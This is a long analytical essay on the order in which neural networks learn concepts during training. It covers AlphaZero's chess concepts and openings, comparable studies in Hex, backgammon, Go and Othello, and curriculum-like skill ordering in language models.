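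AlphaZero's understanding of material changed in at least three ways, which a single onset date would obscure. It began to prefer having more material, learned what the pieces were worth on average, and then moved away from Stockfish's way of scoring them. King safety gained most of its influence before AlphaZero had finished learning the average piece values.

### Many concepts became readable together

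The probes show much less of an order than the regression does. For many concepts, the journal version reports low scores in every layer until about 32,000 steps. After that, the scores rise quickly over the first layers of the network and usually stay flat beyond the tenth. One exception is the score for whether the opponent threatens immediate checkmate, which keeps rising through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers process threats further.

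King safety, threats and mobility gained weight in the evaluations at about the time their probe scores rose sharply, though the checkpoints were too far apart to rule out a short gap. Probes could read imbalance from early layers but not from the last layer before the two outputs, which is consistent with its negligible weight in the evaluations.

Material gained influence first, and a large group of other concepts followed within a fairly short time. Because so many scores rose in the same period, the evidence supports a few broad stages better than a ranking of some two hundred concepts. The broad pattern does not show, for example, whether pins came before forks.

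McGrath and colleagues conclude from the plateau in the scores that their concepts mostly describe the network's earlier layers and that understanding the later ones will require new methods. Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion who co-wrote the study, told Doggers that AlphaZero seemed to find meaning in patterns that make little sense to people. In a follow-up study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), including several of the same researchers, developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero and used its training history to select complex positions. Some concepts that are not on the human list could have emerged before king safety or even material.

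### The rapid adoption of standard openings

The policy head's move probabilities provide evidence without a probe. For roughly the first 25,000 steps, AlphaZero gave all 20 of White's possible first moves similar probabilities, including moves that any club player would reject. It then quickly came to favour two standard ones, moving the pawn in front of the king (e4) or the queen (d4) forward two squares. It fully adopted e4 as a sensible move within about 10,000 more steps.

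Black's replies changed over a similar period. AlphaZero initially gave the four most common pawn replies to e4 (c5, c6, e5 and e6) a combined probability of 20%, as expected if all 20 legal moves were equally likely. Their share rose to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. AlphaZero also adopted some moves and later abandoned them. After both sides had advanced their king's pawns, it briefly favoured advancing White's queen's pawn, then settled on developing the king's knight, the standard human choice.

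AlphaZero's openings changed from 25,000 training steps, and McGrath and colleagues propose that this was when the network had the concepts it needed to recognise good openings. Material and mobility are the obvious candidates, since good opening moves free the pieces without losing any. The timing fits, because AlphaZero learned most of material's importance between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. But almost everything about AlphaZero was improving then, and two abilities can improve together without one depending on the other. To show dependence, researchers would have to limit the network's use of mobility during training and see whether it took longer to adopt the standard openings.

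### Whether concepts arrived in jumps

In a LessWrong discussion of McGrath and colleagues' preprint, one commenter doubted that AlphaZero learns concepts the way people do. The commenter argued that a beginner who grasps the advice to control the centre should suddenly improve in positions where it applies. If AlphaZero learned this way, its performance on certain kinds of puzzle should jump, but the commenter saw nothing that stood out in the plots.

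Nobody in the thread answered this directly. The closest answer is a separate comment on the openings section. It compares the change there to a phase transition, in which AlphaZero makes little progress for a while, then learns key concepts and improves fast. The journal version similarly compares the change to abrupt changes in language models, and notes that AlphaZero adopted e4 in 1% of its training time.

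That percentage is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the length of the run, and the same article calls a million steps an arbitrary training time. If the researchers had stopped at 100,000 steps, the same change would have taken 10% of the run. Those 10,000 steps also added 40% to the 25,000 already completed. A fast change looks more gradual on a logarithmic axis, like the one in the main plot of AlphaZero's first moves, because each tenfold increase in training takes up the same width. If such an axis runs from 1,000 steps to a million, the period from 25,000 to 35,000 fills about 5% of it instead of 1%.

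Averaging can also hide jumps. Each point in the regression summarises 100,000 positions, so a sudden gain in one small class of them would barely change the result. The objection still stands against the claim that AlphaZero learned in human-like steps, because McGrath and colleagues did not report how each checkpoint did on different kinds of puzzle. It is weaker against the order itself, since one concept can start to matter before another even if both grow smoothly.

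### Kramnik's reading of the games

Before seeing the other results, Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, assessed how AlphaZero's play changed during training. The researchers took the checkpoints at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps of one training run and had each consecutive pair play 100 games.

The version at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000. Kramnik thought the earlier version had a crude understanding of material and misjudged it in complex positions, so it entered exchanges that left it behind in material. The later version had a solid grasp of material and took advantage of these mistakes.

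At 64,000 steps, AlphaZero won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik thought the two versions differed mainly in how they handled king safety when each side had a different kind of advantage. The weaker version overestimated its own attacks and underestimated its opponent's, including those that sacrificed material for long-term pressure on the king. He added that the stronger version seemed somewhat better in every respect.

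Kramnik again noted a difference in king safety in the last match. He judged that the version at 128,000 steps was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted material that its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra pieces. He saw less difference in positional play and in endgames, the phase when few pieces remain. The printed result of 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses adds up to only 80 games, so at least one number must be wrong or some games are missing.

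These readings agree with the regression, in which material gained most of its weight by about 30,000 steps and king safety rose substantially from about 32,000. The agreement is some evidence for this order, because Kramnik formed his view from the games alone. But he is one reader, and a strong player already expects beginners to learn about material before attack and defence.

The matches could also produce this pattern. When one player keeps losing pieces, that mistake dominates the games, so a viewer has little chance to see whether the other player also protects the king better. Differences in king safety become visible once both players have stopped giving material away. Kramnik's account shows which weakness decided the games at each stage, but it is weaker evidence about which concepts the network was learning at the time.

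### The claim that tactics came before positional skill

Doggers also reports Kramnik's impression that AlphaZero acquired tactical skills before positional ones. In the preprint, the researchers tested this by playing checkpoints against each other from two sets of openings. The tactical set included the Najdorf and the King's Indian, which tend to lead to sharp attacking play. The positional set included the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined, which tend to lead to slower manoeuvring.

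They measured improvement in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent should achieve an average score, with draws counted as half a win, of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

In the first comparison, the later checkpoint was 365 Elo points stronger in the tactical openings and 343 points stronger in the positional ones. In the next comparison, the gains were 152 and 123 points. The researchers call the difference between the tactical and positional gains slight. Under the Elo formula, the first pair of gains corresponds to expected scores of about 89% and 88%, and the second to about 71% and 67%.

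Chance could explain gaps of that size in short matches. If each figure came from 100 games, as in the matches that Kramnik reviewed, random variation would typically shift the difference between the two scores by three or four percentage points. Confirming the one-point gap in the first comparison would take about 2,000 games from each set of openings.

Positional openings also tend to produce more draws, which reduces the stronger version's Elo lead, and playing more games would not correct this. Suppose the stronger version wins four times as often as it loses in both sets, but draws 20% of the tactical games and 40% of the positional ones. It then scores 74% in the tactical set and 68% in the positional set, which correspond to leads of about 182 and 131 Elo points. The 51-point gap comes entirely from the draws and is larger than either gap in the preprint.

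The gains also don't show that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. If it had, the lead in tactical gains should have shrunk or reversed at some point as positional skill caught up, but in these two comparisons it grew from 22 points to 29. Positional skill may have caught up later in training, or the two skills may have improved at the same time at slightly different rates.

The labels on the openings are also imprecise. A game that begins quietly can be decided by a single missed capture, particularly between players as weak as the early checkpoints, so the positional set tests tactics too. A more direct test would give every checkpoint two sets of puzzles, one where the best move wins material by force and one where it brings a lasting advantage, matched for how hard other players find them. The preprint's results would look much the same whether or not Kramnik's impression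 is right. According to Doggers, the researchers regard the evidence as circumstantial and say that the order in which AlphaZero acquires skills needs further work.

### Agreement between training runs

A sequence seen in one training run could be due to chance in the starting weights or in the games played. McGrath and colleagues therefore probed a second run with different random starting weights, and for the journal version they averaged the regression over three runs. On average, material gained influence early, and mobility and king safety gained it later.

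A curve averaged across runs does not show the order within each run. One run could learn mobility unusually early and another unusually late, and the average would still put mobility in the middle. Material probably comes before king safety in individual runs, because the gap between them is large. But king safety, threats and mobility all rise in the same period, so their order could easily differ from run to run.

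AlphaZero's choice of openings differed between trained networks. In the Ruy Lopez, White's third move brings out a bishop to attack a knight. Black can reply by bringing out the other knight, which is the Berlin defence, or by advancing the a-pawn to challenge the bishop. Many strong players now consider the two replies equally good. Of four fully trained networks, two gave probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9% to the Berlin. The other two gave it 5.5% and 7.7%, and preferred the pawn move, at 89.2% and 85.8%.

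These strong and opposite preferences are not surprising if the moves really are equally good, because game results would not correct a network that drifted towards either one. But a network that ignores material loses games, so training pushes every run to learn it. The runs could therefore learn the same broad concepts first and still prefer different moves in particular positions.

Nenad Tomašev, one of the researchers, told Doggers that the runs agreed to some extent, but that the stability was "by no means absolute" and training sometimes progressed a little differently. All of these runs used the same network design and training procedure. Their agreement shows that the random start has little effect on the broad order, but not whether a different network or a different way of generating games would change it.

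### AlphaZero and the history of human chess

Tomašev wanted to know whether chess knowledge develops in a natural order. Researchers can't rerun human history to see whether players would discover the same ideas in the same sequence, but they can retrain AlphaZero as often as they like. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared how AlphaZero's choice of first move changed during training with five centuries of recorded human games.

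They measured the variety of first moves by entropy. If move $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

AlphaZero began with an even choice among all 20 first moves, which has an entropy of $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits. After a million steps, the entropy was about 2.8 to 3.0 bits in the preprint, depending on the run, and averaged 2.86 bits in the journal version, equivalent to an even choice among roughly seven moves.

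Human play, by contrast, became more varied. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone opened with e4, and the entropy of the first move was only 0.33 bits, equivalent to little more than a single move. As players came to accept d4 and more flexible first moves, the entropy rose to 1.87 bits in top-level play by the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to between three and four equally popular moves.

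The entropy of AlphaZero's first-move choices fell while that of human players rose, partly because the two started from different places. A network with random weights has nearly the highest possible entropy, so AlphaZero's almost had to fall. Human players began with a strong shared opinion about the best first move, so theirs had plenty of room to rise. McGrath and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear, and note that the human records reflect the collective knowledge of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's training includes its games as a beginner. They also warn against reading too much into AlphaZero's final preference for d4, because its self-play games were quick and included randomness to encourage exploration. That randomness may also help explain why its choices remained more varied than those of modern grandmasters.

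Human players long considered the Berlin defence slightly inferior to the pawn move, and it became popular at the top level only after Kramnik used it in his world championship match against Garry Kasparov in 2000. One run of AlphaZero adopted it rapidly after about 100,000 training steps, without a comparable period of neglect. But two of the four networks ended up preferring the older pawn move, so AlphaZero's training does not always lead to the Berlin.

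These findings don't contradict the resemblance to human beginners, because AlphaZero's training could resemble a beginner's progress over a few years without resembling the history of opening theory over five centuries. However, the evidence for the resemblance to beginners is weaker. The researchers could compare AlphaZero's openings with a large archive of human games, but for the order of concepts they had only the common experience of chess players and teachers, with no matching measurements of people as they learned.

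### Repeating the study on another engine

Outside researchers cannot rerun the analysis on the original networks. McGrath and colleagues published their move data and the components they found in AlphaZero's activations, but said that sharing the program's code and weights was technically infeasible. To check the findings independently, outside researchers need another chess engine and checkpoints from its training.

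A limited search found no such repetition from 2025 or 2026, on Leela Chess Zero or any other engine. It did find studies of layers in networks that had finished training. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) analyses how a 15-layer version of Leela represents future moves. Sandmann and colleagues tracked Stockfish's concepts through Leela's layers and found that the network's preferences for most of them stayed fairly constant from layer 6 to layer 10. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes the AlphaZero study as one of the first on the interpretability of chess networks, but examines how the use of layers changes with a skill setting while the weights stay fixed.

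Leela would be a demanding test of the sequence because the recent versions in these studies are transformers. In a transformer, any square can exchange information with any other in a single layer, whereas AlphaZero's convolutions combine only neighbouring squares. This should make long-range threats and attacks on the king easier for Leela to compute. If material still gained influence well before king safety, AlphaZero's architecture would be a less likely cause of the order.

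## Other games: Hex, Go, backgammon, Othello and chess without self-play

The main evidence against a fixed order of learning comes from Hex. Lovering and colleagues examined a program that learned the game through self-play and tree search, as AlphaZero learned chess, and saw no obvious order in which it learned the concepts they tested. Accounts of backgammon, Go and Othello programs are more like the chess sequence, with simple ideas learned first, but most rest on much less rigorous evidence.

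### Nine concepts in Hex

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board of hexagonal cells. A cell away from the edges touches six others. Pieces never move or leave the board. A game cannot end in a draw, and the first player wins with perfect play.

The simplest of the nine concepts is the bridge, a link between two pieces that the opponent cannot cut with one move. The crescent, the trapezoid and the span are larger patterns that also guarantee a connection, and edge templates guarantee one between a piece and the side of the board. Two concepts concern ladders, in which one player pushes along an edge and the other blocks every move. The blocker wins in a "bottleneck", and the attacker wins in an "escape", where the attacker already has a piece further along. The last two concepts are dead cells, which cannot affect the result, and captured cells, which in effect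 already belong to one side. Neither player should fill either kind.

Bridges occur inside several of the larger patterns. If networks learned complex concepts by assembling simple ones, the bridge should have come first.

Lovering and colleagues took the program from an earlier study by Andy Jones of how playing strength grows with computing power. The main network has eight layers of 512 units and plays on a 9-by-9 board. The researchers tested 21 checkpoints, using 2,500 generated boards per concept for the probes and the forced-win boards described earlier for the behavioural tests. They repeated the measurements with three random seeds, which changed the boards and probes but not the network's training, so the error bars do not show whether a retrained network would learn the concepts at the same times. They also report their key results for three networks of other sizes, which makes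 it somewhat less likely that the findings are a fluke of one training run.

### Behaviour improved before the probes did

The program began to do better on the behavioural tests about halfway through training. Its pass rates rose earlier with search than with the policy head alone. By the end, it could use all seven concepts that help a player connect, but it still filled useless cells in about a quarter of the tests.

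Some learning appeared before the pass rate began to rise. Lovering and colleagues detected it by counting how often the correct move scored more than one standard deviation above the average move. This threshold is low. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one move in six would exceed it, so on a board with 60 empty cells the correct move could qualify with nine others scoring as high or higher. The researchers call this early information "pre-conceptual". For the bridge, it developed into reliable play about 60% of the way through training.

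Behaviour improved before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues infer that tree search finds the concepts first and that the network then learns them, because training pushes the policy head to copy the moves that search selects. One might expect the opposite order in chess, where a network could plausibly represent king safety for some time before acting on it.

The gap between behaviour and probes is partly due to measurement. The low 5% threshold for onset is sensitive to noise, and the behavioural score is noisier. If a program passes 10% of its tests, chance typically moves the result on 100 boards by three percentage points, compared with under two points for a probe that is 80% accurate on 500 test boards. Noise is therefore more likely to make onset appear early in the behavioural tests. The lead of search over the policy head is better evidence, because both were tested on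 the same boards and scored the same way.

Even so, the search needed the network's help to find the concepts. It examined 64 positions per move. With 60 empty cells, there are 3,540 ways to play a move and a reply, so the search could examine only a small fraction and relied on the network to choose which. Its improvement halfway through training probably came from better guidance by the network as well as from the search itself. The probes may have missed that guidance.

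### Board geometry did not come first

Recognising a bridge requires knowing which cells touch. The Hex network has to learn this from games because its first layer, unlike AlphaZero's convolutions, gives neighbouring cells no special role.

Lovering and colleagues suspected that the network might spend the first half of training doing so. To check, they took the first-layer weights attached to each cell, which form a list of numbers called the cell's embedding. They then computed the dot product for every pair of cells $i$ and $j$:

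$$s_{ij} = e_i \cdot e_j$$

A large $s_{ij}$ means that the first layer treats pieces on the two cells alike. For each cell, the researchers ranked the others by this score and compared the ranking with the true distances on the board. The ranking began to match the distances better about halfway through training, after results on the behavioural tests had started to improve. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the top-ranked cells for each cell were nearly the same as its true neighbours.

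This is the most surprising result in the study, because the network would seem to need geometry to learn anything else. This may be partly because the search already has the rules of Hex and can detect a completed chain. The network might also learn to answer an intrusion into a bridge in the places where bridges often occur, without a consistent map of all 81 cells. The test covers only the first layer, so it would miss geometry that appears only in later layers. The result suggests that the network doesn't need a complete map before it can learn anything else, though its first improvements may still have involved some geometry.

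Lovering and colleagues conclude that concepts of different complexity develop in parallel, with no "obvious order or curriculum".

### Why Hex may differ from chess

Hex has no equivalent of material, the concept that stands out as learned early in AlphaZero's training. Neither player can capture, and the two sides' piece counts never differ by more than one, so counting pieces doesn't show who is winning.

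Apart from material, chess and Hex look more alike. In chess, king safety, threats and mobility all gained weight in the same period, and probes could detect many concepts at about the same time, similar to what Lovering and colleagues saw in Hex. Their study is strong evidence against a detailed order of learning among similar concepts, and weaker evidence against a simple first stage followed by everything else.

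In Hex, the average usefulness of each cell could play the role that material plays in chess. Central pieces tend to be more useful than pieces near a corner, and a network could learn this without recognising any pattern. None of the nine concepts is of this kind. Researchers could test whether the Hex network learns this first by regressing its value output on how central each player's pieces are, and checking whether the weight on centrality rises before the network responds to bridges.

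The nine concepts also resemble one another, since all of the useful patterns help a player make or block a connection. Chess concepts such as material and king safety are much less alike. A study of more closely related chess concepts, such as nine kinds of fork, might not have found much of an order either.

The networks differ too. The Hex network had to learn the board's geometry, which may have delayed all the Hex concepts until the middle of training and made them emerge close together. Training a convolutional network on Hex, with the same tests and more frequent checkpoints, would show how much of the result comes from the architecture.

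### Simple values first in backgammon

Long before AlphaZero, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a small network that learned simple concepts first as it taught itself backgammon.

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces, called checkers, along a track in opposite directions. A player can hit an opponent's lone checker, known as a blot, and send it back to the start. Two or more checkers on one location make a "point", which the opponent cannot land on. A player whose checkers are all in the last quarter of the track can begin removing them, and the first to remove them all wins.

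In Tesauro's first experiments, the network's only input was the number of each side's checkers at each location. It chose moves for both players by scoring every position it could reach with the current roll and picking the best. After each move, a learning rule called TD(λ) changed its weights:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-k}\, \nabla_w Y_k$$

$Y_t$ is the network's prediction of the result at move $t$, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the prediction at move $k$. If the prediction goes up after a move, the rule raises the earlier predictions, with less correction for older ones when $\lambda$ is below 1. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$.

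Within a few thousand games, the backgammon networks had learned to hit the opponent, avoid leaving blots and build new points. More sophisticated concepts emerged after several tens of thousands of games. The best network of this type trained for 200,000 games, so learning the early skills took a few per cent of its training.

Tesauro noticed that a linear function of the input could express all the early concepts. Such a function gives every feature $x_i$ a fixed value $w_i$ and adds them up:

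$$V(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

A linear function can represent "blots are bad", but not that a feature is good in one position and bad in another. Tesauro's example is the 7 point, just outside a player's home area. Holding it early in the game blocks the opponent and gives the player's other checkers a safe place to land. Once those checkers are home, the ones on the 7 point are stragglers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding the point is worth 0.10 in 80% of positions and −0.05 in the rest. A linear function must give it one fixed value, and the best value on average is about $0.8 \times 0.10 - 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.07$. This is roughly right in most positions but has the wrong sign in the remaining 20%.

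According to Tesauro, the linear strategy the network learned early was already better than a typical human beginner's. He suggested that the network learns the linear part of the evaluation first and the context-dependent parts later.

Tesauro's interpretation of how the network played is plausible, but the article does not measure it directly. A direct test would be to fit a linear function of the board to the network's outputs at each checkpoint. If Tesauro is right, the fit should be close early in training, then worsen as the network learns exceptions.

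Tesauro's account fits the chess results well. Material is a linear function of AlphaZero's input, but king safety is not, because how much a missing pawn matters depends on where the king and the attackers are. TD-Gammon trained without tree search, so an early simple stage can occur without it.

He expected linear functions to be less useful in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it, and thought such functions might play worse than a human beginner. This is compatible with AlphaZero learning about material first, because a network can learn a simple rule early and still play badly with it, as AlphaZero's early checkpoints did.

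Whether a concept is linear also depends on the network's input. Tesauro later added hand-built features that experts considered important, such as the strength of a blockade. With blockade strength in the input, "strong blockades are good" becomes a linear concept, and if his explanation is right, the network should learn it much earlier. He reports that the extra features made the final program far stronger, but does not say whether they changed the order of learning.

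### Capturing early and ladders late in Go

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, learned Go from self-play. According to DeepMind (2017), its only input was the black and white stones on the board, while earlier versions of AlphaGo also received some hand-engineered features.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player captures an opponent's group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) includes games from three stages of a training run that lasted about three days. After 3 hours, the program greedily captured stones, "much like a human beginner". After 19 hours, its play showed the basics of territory, influence and life-and-death (whether a surrounded group can survive). By 70 hours, it was playing balanced games with several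 battles at once.

The run took 700,000 training steps, so if the steps were evenly spread, 3 hours is about 29,000 steps. AlphaZero learned most of the importance of material in chess between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. The games and batch sizes differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but an early focus on capturing is what one would expect if Go networks also learned something like material first.

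The evidence for these stages is weak. Silver and colleagues describe each one from a single fast game. They did not count captures across many games or test the network on positions where capturing is a mistake. Greedy play at 3 hours may also reflect the opponent, an equally weak copy of the program, as much as what the network had learned.

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" records when well-known human corner sequences first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's self-play and how often the program used them. After 10 hours, its most common corner sequence contained a weak move. After 47 hours, it favoured a sequence that professionals also play often, and it later switched to a new variation. The frequencies are more informative than the first appearances, because a program that plays 4.9 million games with some randomness will play many sequences by chance before it prefers them.

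Ladders are the best-known exception to human-like learning in Go. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one empty point beside it. The defender extends the group to escape, and the attacker again leaves it with one empty point. This exchange repeats diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured, unless another of the defender's stones is in the way. In that case the group escapes, and the attacker's position is usually badly damaged.

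Ladders are among the first tactics people learn in Go. AlphaGo Zero learned them only "much later in training", which Silver and colleagues found surprising. They don't say when this happened or describe a test for it, so the evidence suggests only that ladders came late, without placing them at a specific point in the order.

A likely reason is that different things are difficult for people and networks. A person can follow a ladder by repeating one rule and looking for a stone in its path. AlphaGo Zero's network has no such loop and, like AlphaZero's, needs many convolutional layers before a distant stone can affect its evaluation of the group. Tree search can follow the moves one by one, but a ladder that crosses the board is dozens of moves long, and the search will go that deep only if the network keeps rating the next move highly.

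*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, as reaching superhuman strength after two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors. Lovering and colleagues note that its developers found it, too, had only partly mastered ladders. This is evidence of a lasting weakness. It doesn't show when ELF OpenGo began to learn ladders, but it makes it less likely that AlphaGo Zero's late learning was an accident of one run. Norelli and Panconesi (2021), in *OLIVAW*, mention that KataGo, a faster-learning Go program, relies partly on aids that people built for Go, including a ladder indicator.

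Probes easily detected ladders in Hex, perhaps because the ladders run along the edges and come in few forms. Despite the shared name, this task differs from reading a ladder in Go, because the probes only had to recognise the pattern, while a Go player has to work out how the ladder ends.

### Corners before the centre in Othello

OLIVAW plays Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of their own. The player with more discs at the end wins. A disc in a corner can never be flipped, because it cannot lie between two others.

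Norelli and Panconesi trained the Othello program OLIVAW with a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero's method. In 30 days it went through 20 generations, each a network that had beaten the one before, and played about 50,000 games against itself. They mapped the locations of crucial moves and found that these were concentrated in the corners in early generations and shifted towards the centre in later ones. They compared this with human beginners, who fixate on corners before they appreciate quieter moves.

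The early stage fits Tesauro's account, since a corner is valuable almost regardless of the rest of the board and a linear function can represent that. The later shift is harder to interpret because once both sides guard their corners, the decisive moves have to happen elsewhere, even if the network values corners as much as ever. Kramnik's reading of AlphaZero's matches has the same problem.

During training, Norelli and Panconesi also raised OLIVAW's search from 100 simulations per move to 200 after the fourth generation and to 400 after the eleventh, and they lowered the learning rate at about the same points. Deeper search makes it easier to find moves whose benefits come later, which could by itself shift attention towards the centre. A single training run cannot separate this effect from what the network learned.

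### A chess network that learned from fixed examples

In all the programs so far, the training games changed as the program improved. Training on a fixed collection of positions removes this complication. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a chess network on a fixed set of about 525 million positions from online games, each labelled with the best move according to Stockfish. The network, a transformer with 270 million weights, takes the position as a line of text and gives a probability to each of 1,968 conceivable moves, without any search.

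The program doesn't prevent the network from choosing an illegal move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random choice would be legal about 1.5% of the time. Unlike AlphaZero, which starts with the rules of chess, this network has to learn them from examples.

Before training, the network spread its probability almost evenly. It first learned to move its own side's pieces. Its top choice then became legal, and after that it gave most of its total probability to legal moves. It reached both of these later stages on familiar boards before unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar boards had features that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as three white queens or two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. Mészáros and colleagues had removed all such positions from the training data. Most of the change happened in the first million of ten million training steps. By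 the end, the network's top choice was legal in all the familiar puzzles and 99.6% of the unfamiliar ones.

Much of this order follows from the definitions. A legal move always moves one of the player's own pieces, so the probability on those pieces can never be lower than the probability on legal moves. If both are measured against the same threshold, "own pieces" must reach it first or at the same time. The network's top choice can also become legal long before most of its probability is on legal moves, because it might give 20% to one legal move and spread the other 80% thinly over hundreds of illegal ones.

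For the last stage, Mészáros and colleagues measure the total probability the network puts on legal moves. A network that put all its probability on a single legal move would get a perfect score. The result therefore shows that the network learned to avoid illegal moves, but not that it was starting to identify all legal moves, which is how they describe this stage.

The network first followed the rules on the kinds of board it had trained on, and soon afterwards on boards it had never seen. This gap is more informative because it compares the same measure on two sets of positions. The evidence for the "own pieces" stage is weaker, since the paper illustrates it with one puzzle.

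None of this shows whether a network trained on fixed examples would learn material before king safety. The transformer predicts moves and has no value head, so researchers cannot repeat the regression that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero. They could instead test its checkpoints on two sets of puzzles, one where the best move wins a piece and one where it protects the king. If material still came first, researchers would not need changes in the self-play games to explain the order.

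### Othello squares that do not affect the next move

Researchers have also trained transformers to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves. The input does not include the board, but probes can read the state of each square from the network's activations. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so it is not obvious why the network would represent them.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that probes decoded squares that don't matter for the next move less accurately than squares that do, especially in deeper layers. To find out how the network learned the squares that don't matter, they split every training update into three parts, which came from predicting the next move, predicting later moves, and sharing weights across all positions in the list of moves.

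For squares with no effect on the next move, the first part's contribution could not be distinguished from zero, but the other two parts did contribute. The combined push towards representing a square was still much weaker for these squares (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 10.1 on the paper's scale) than for squares that affect the next move (12.1 to 19.1).

The Othello experiment does not show that the network learned these squares later, because it adds up the contributions over the whole of training and tests the probes on the finished network. Two squares could have the same total even if the network learned one at the start and the other near the end. Probing the same squares at successive checkpoints would show when the network learned each one.

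| Game | Training method | What came first | What came late | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Self-play with tree search | No clear first concept; search passed the tests before the policy head did | Probe accuracy and board geometry, after the first gains in behaviour | Probes and behavioural tests at 21 checkpoints |
| Backgammon (TD-Gammon) | Self-play without tree search | Hitting, playing safe, building points | Values that depend on the rest of the position | Tesauro's observations of early play |
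| Go (AlphaGo Zero) | Self-play with tree search | Capturing stones | Ladders | Descriptions of sample games |
| Othello (OLIVAW) | Self-play with tree search | Corners | The centre | Locations of crucial moves in one run |
| Chess (transformer) | Stockfish's moves in fixed positions | Moving its own pieces | Giving most of its probability to legal moves on unfamiliar boards | Move probabilities in one run |

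## The sequence in language models

A language model trains only to predict the next token of a text, but it learns skills as different as spelling, translation and arithmetic. Open models from several developers acquire simple text skills in a similar order. The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested the hypothesis that skills emerge in a stable order across models and that a combined skill emerges after its component skills. They call this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis.

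Unlike a program that learns by self-play, a language model doesn't change its own training data as it improves. The Pythia developers also shuffled the text before training, so the order in which those models learned concepts could not have come from the order of the text.

### Ninety-one tasks

Liu and colleagues wrote 91 tasks, of which 53 are simple. Some involve manipulating text, such as copying "gTpigTHK". Others require the model to change a word's form ("run" to "running"), translate, recall a fact, do a sum or draw a logical conclusion. The other 38 are composites that chain simple tasks together. In one, the model must write the "-ing" form of a verb in capitals, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". The model has to infer each task from solved examples in the prompt (in-context learning).

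The models are three sizes of OLMo-2, one OLMo-3, several sizes of Pythia, and Amber and Crystal from the LLM360 project. They have between 410 million and 13 billion weights. The paper's text gives a total of nine models, but its main table lists ten, including a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights that the text omits. About 20 checkpoints of each model cover the first trillion tokens of training, or the first 300 billion for Pythia.

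The models first learned to copy and to work out whom a pronoun refers to in a simple sentence. Changing case came next, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic, harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks came last.

For each pair of models, Liu and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders, using 80% accuracy as the threshold. Across the 45 pairs, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, even though Amber's training data are mostly ordinary language and Crystal's lean towards computer code.

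A model's strength seems to matter as much as its family. The smallest OLMo-2 model had a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia 1.4B, a model of similar size from another developer, but only 0.72 with the largest OLMo-2 model.

Earlier studies had found similar orders with narrower tests. According to Liu and colleagues, *Probing Across Time* (2021), which followed the language model RoBERTa through training, found that models acquire syntax and facts at different rates. They also cite earlier work showing that different architectures learn grammar in a consistent order. The only comparison with people they mention is by Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2025), who found that language models learn mathematical skills in an order that correlates with the human curriculum. However, the curriculum reflects when schools teach a skill, which may differ from when children master it.

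### Agreement from shared failures

The average of 0.81 probably overstates how similar the models' learning orders are, because tasks that neither model learned are tied for last place and raise the average.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two models both fail at a fraction $f$ of the tasks and learn the rest in completely unrelated orders. If there are many tasks, the expected correlation is about

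$$\rho = \frac{3f}{3f + (1-f)^2}$$

$\rho$ is 0.69 if they share failures on a third of the tasks and 0.86 if they share failures on half. Some shared failures are certain, because twelve of the composites require the model to write a word backwards, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training. Those twelve alone would give a correlation of 0.34.

Liu and colleagues also compared four definitions of onset on the 36 pairs that nine models make:

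| Definition of onset | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Agreement drops sharply under the relative thresholds, which Liu and colleagues attribute to weak models. Another reason could be that relative thresholds remove the large group of shared failures at the end of the order, since almost every task reaches some fraction of its own best score.

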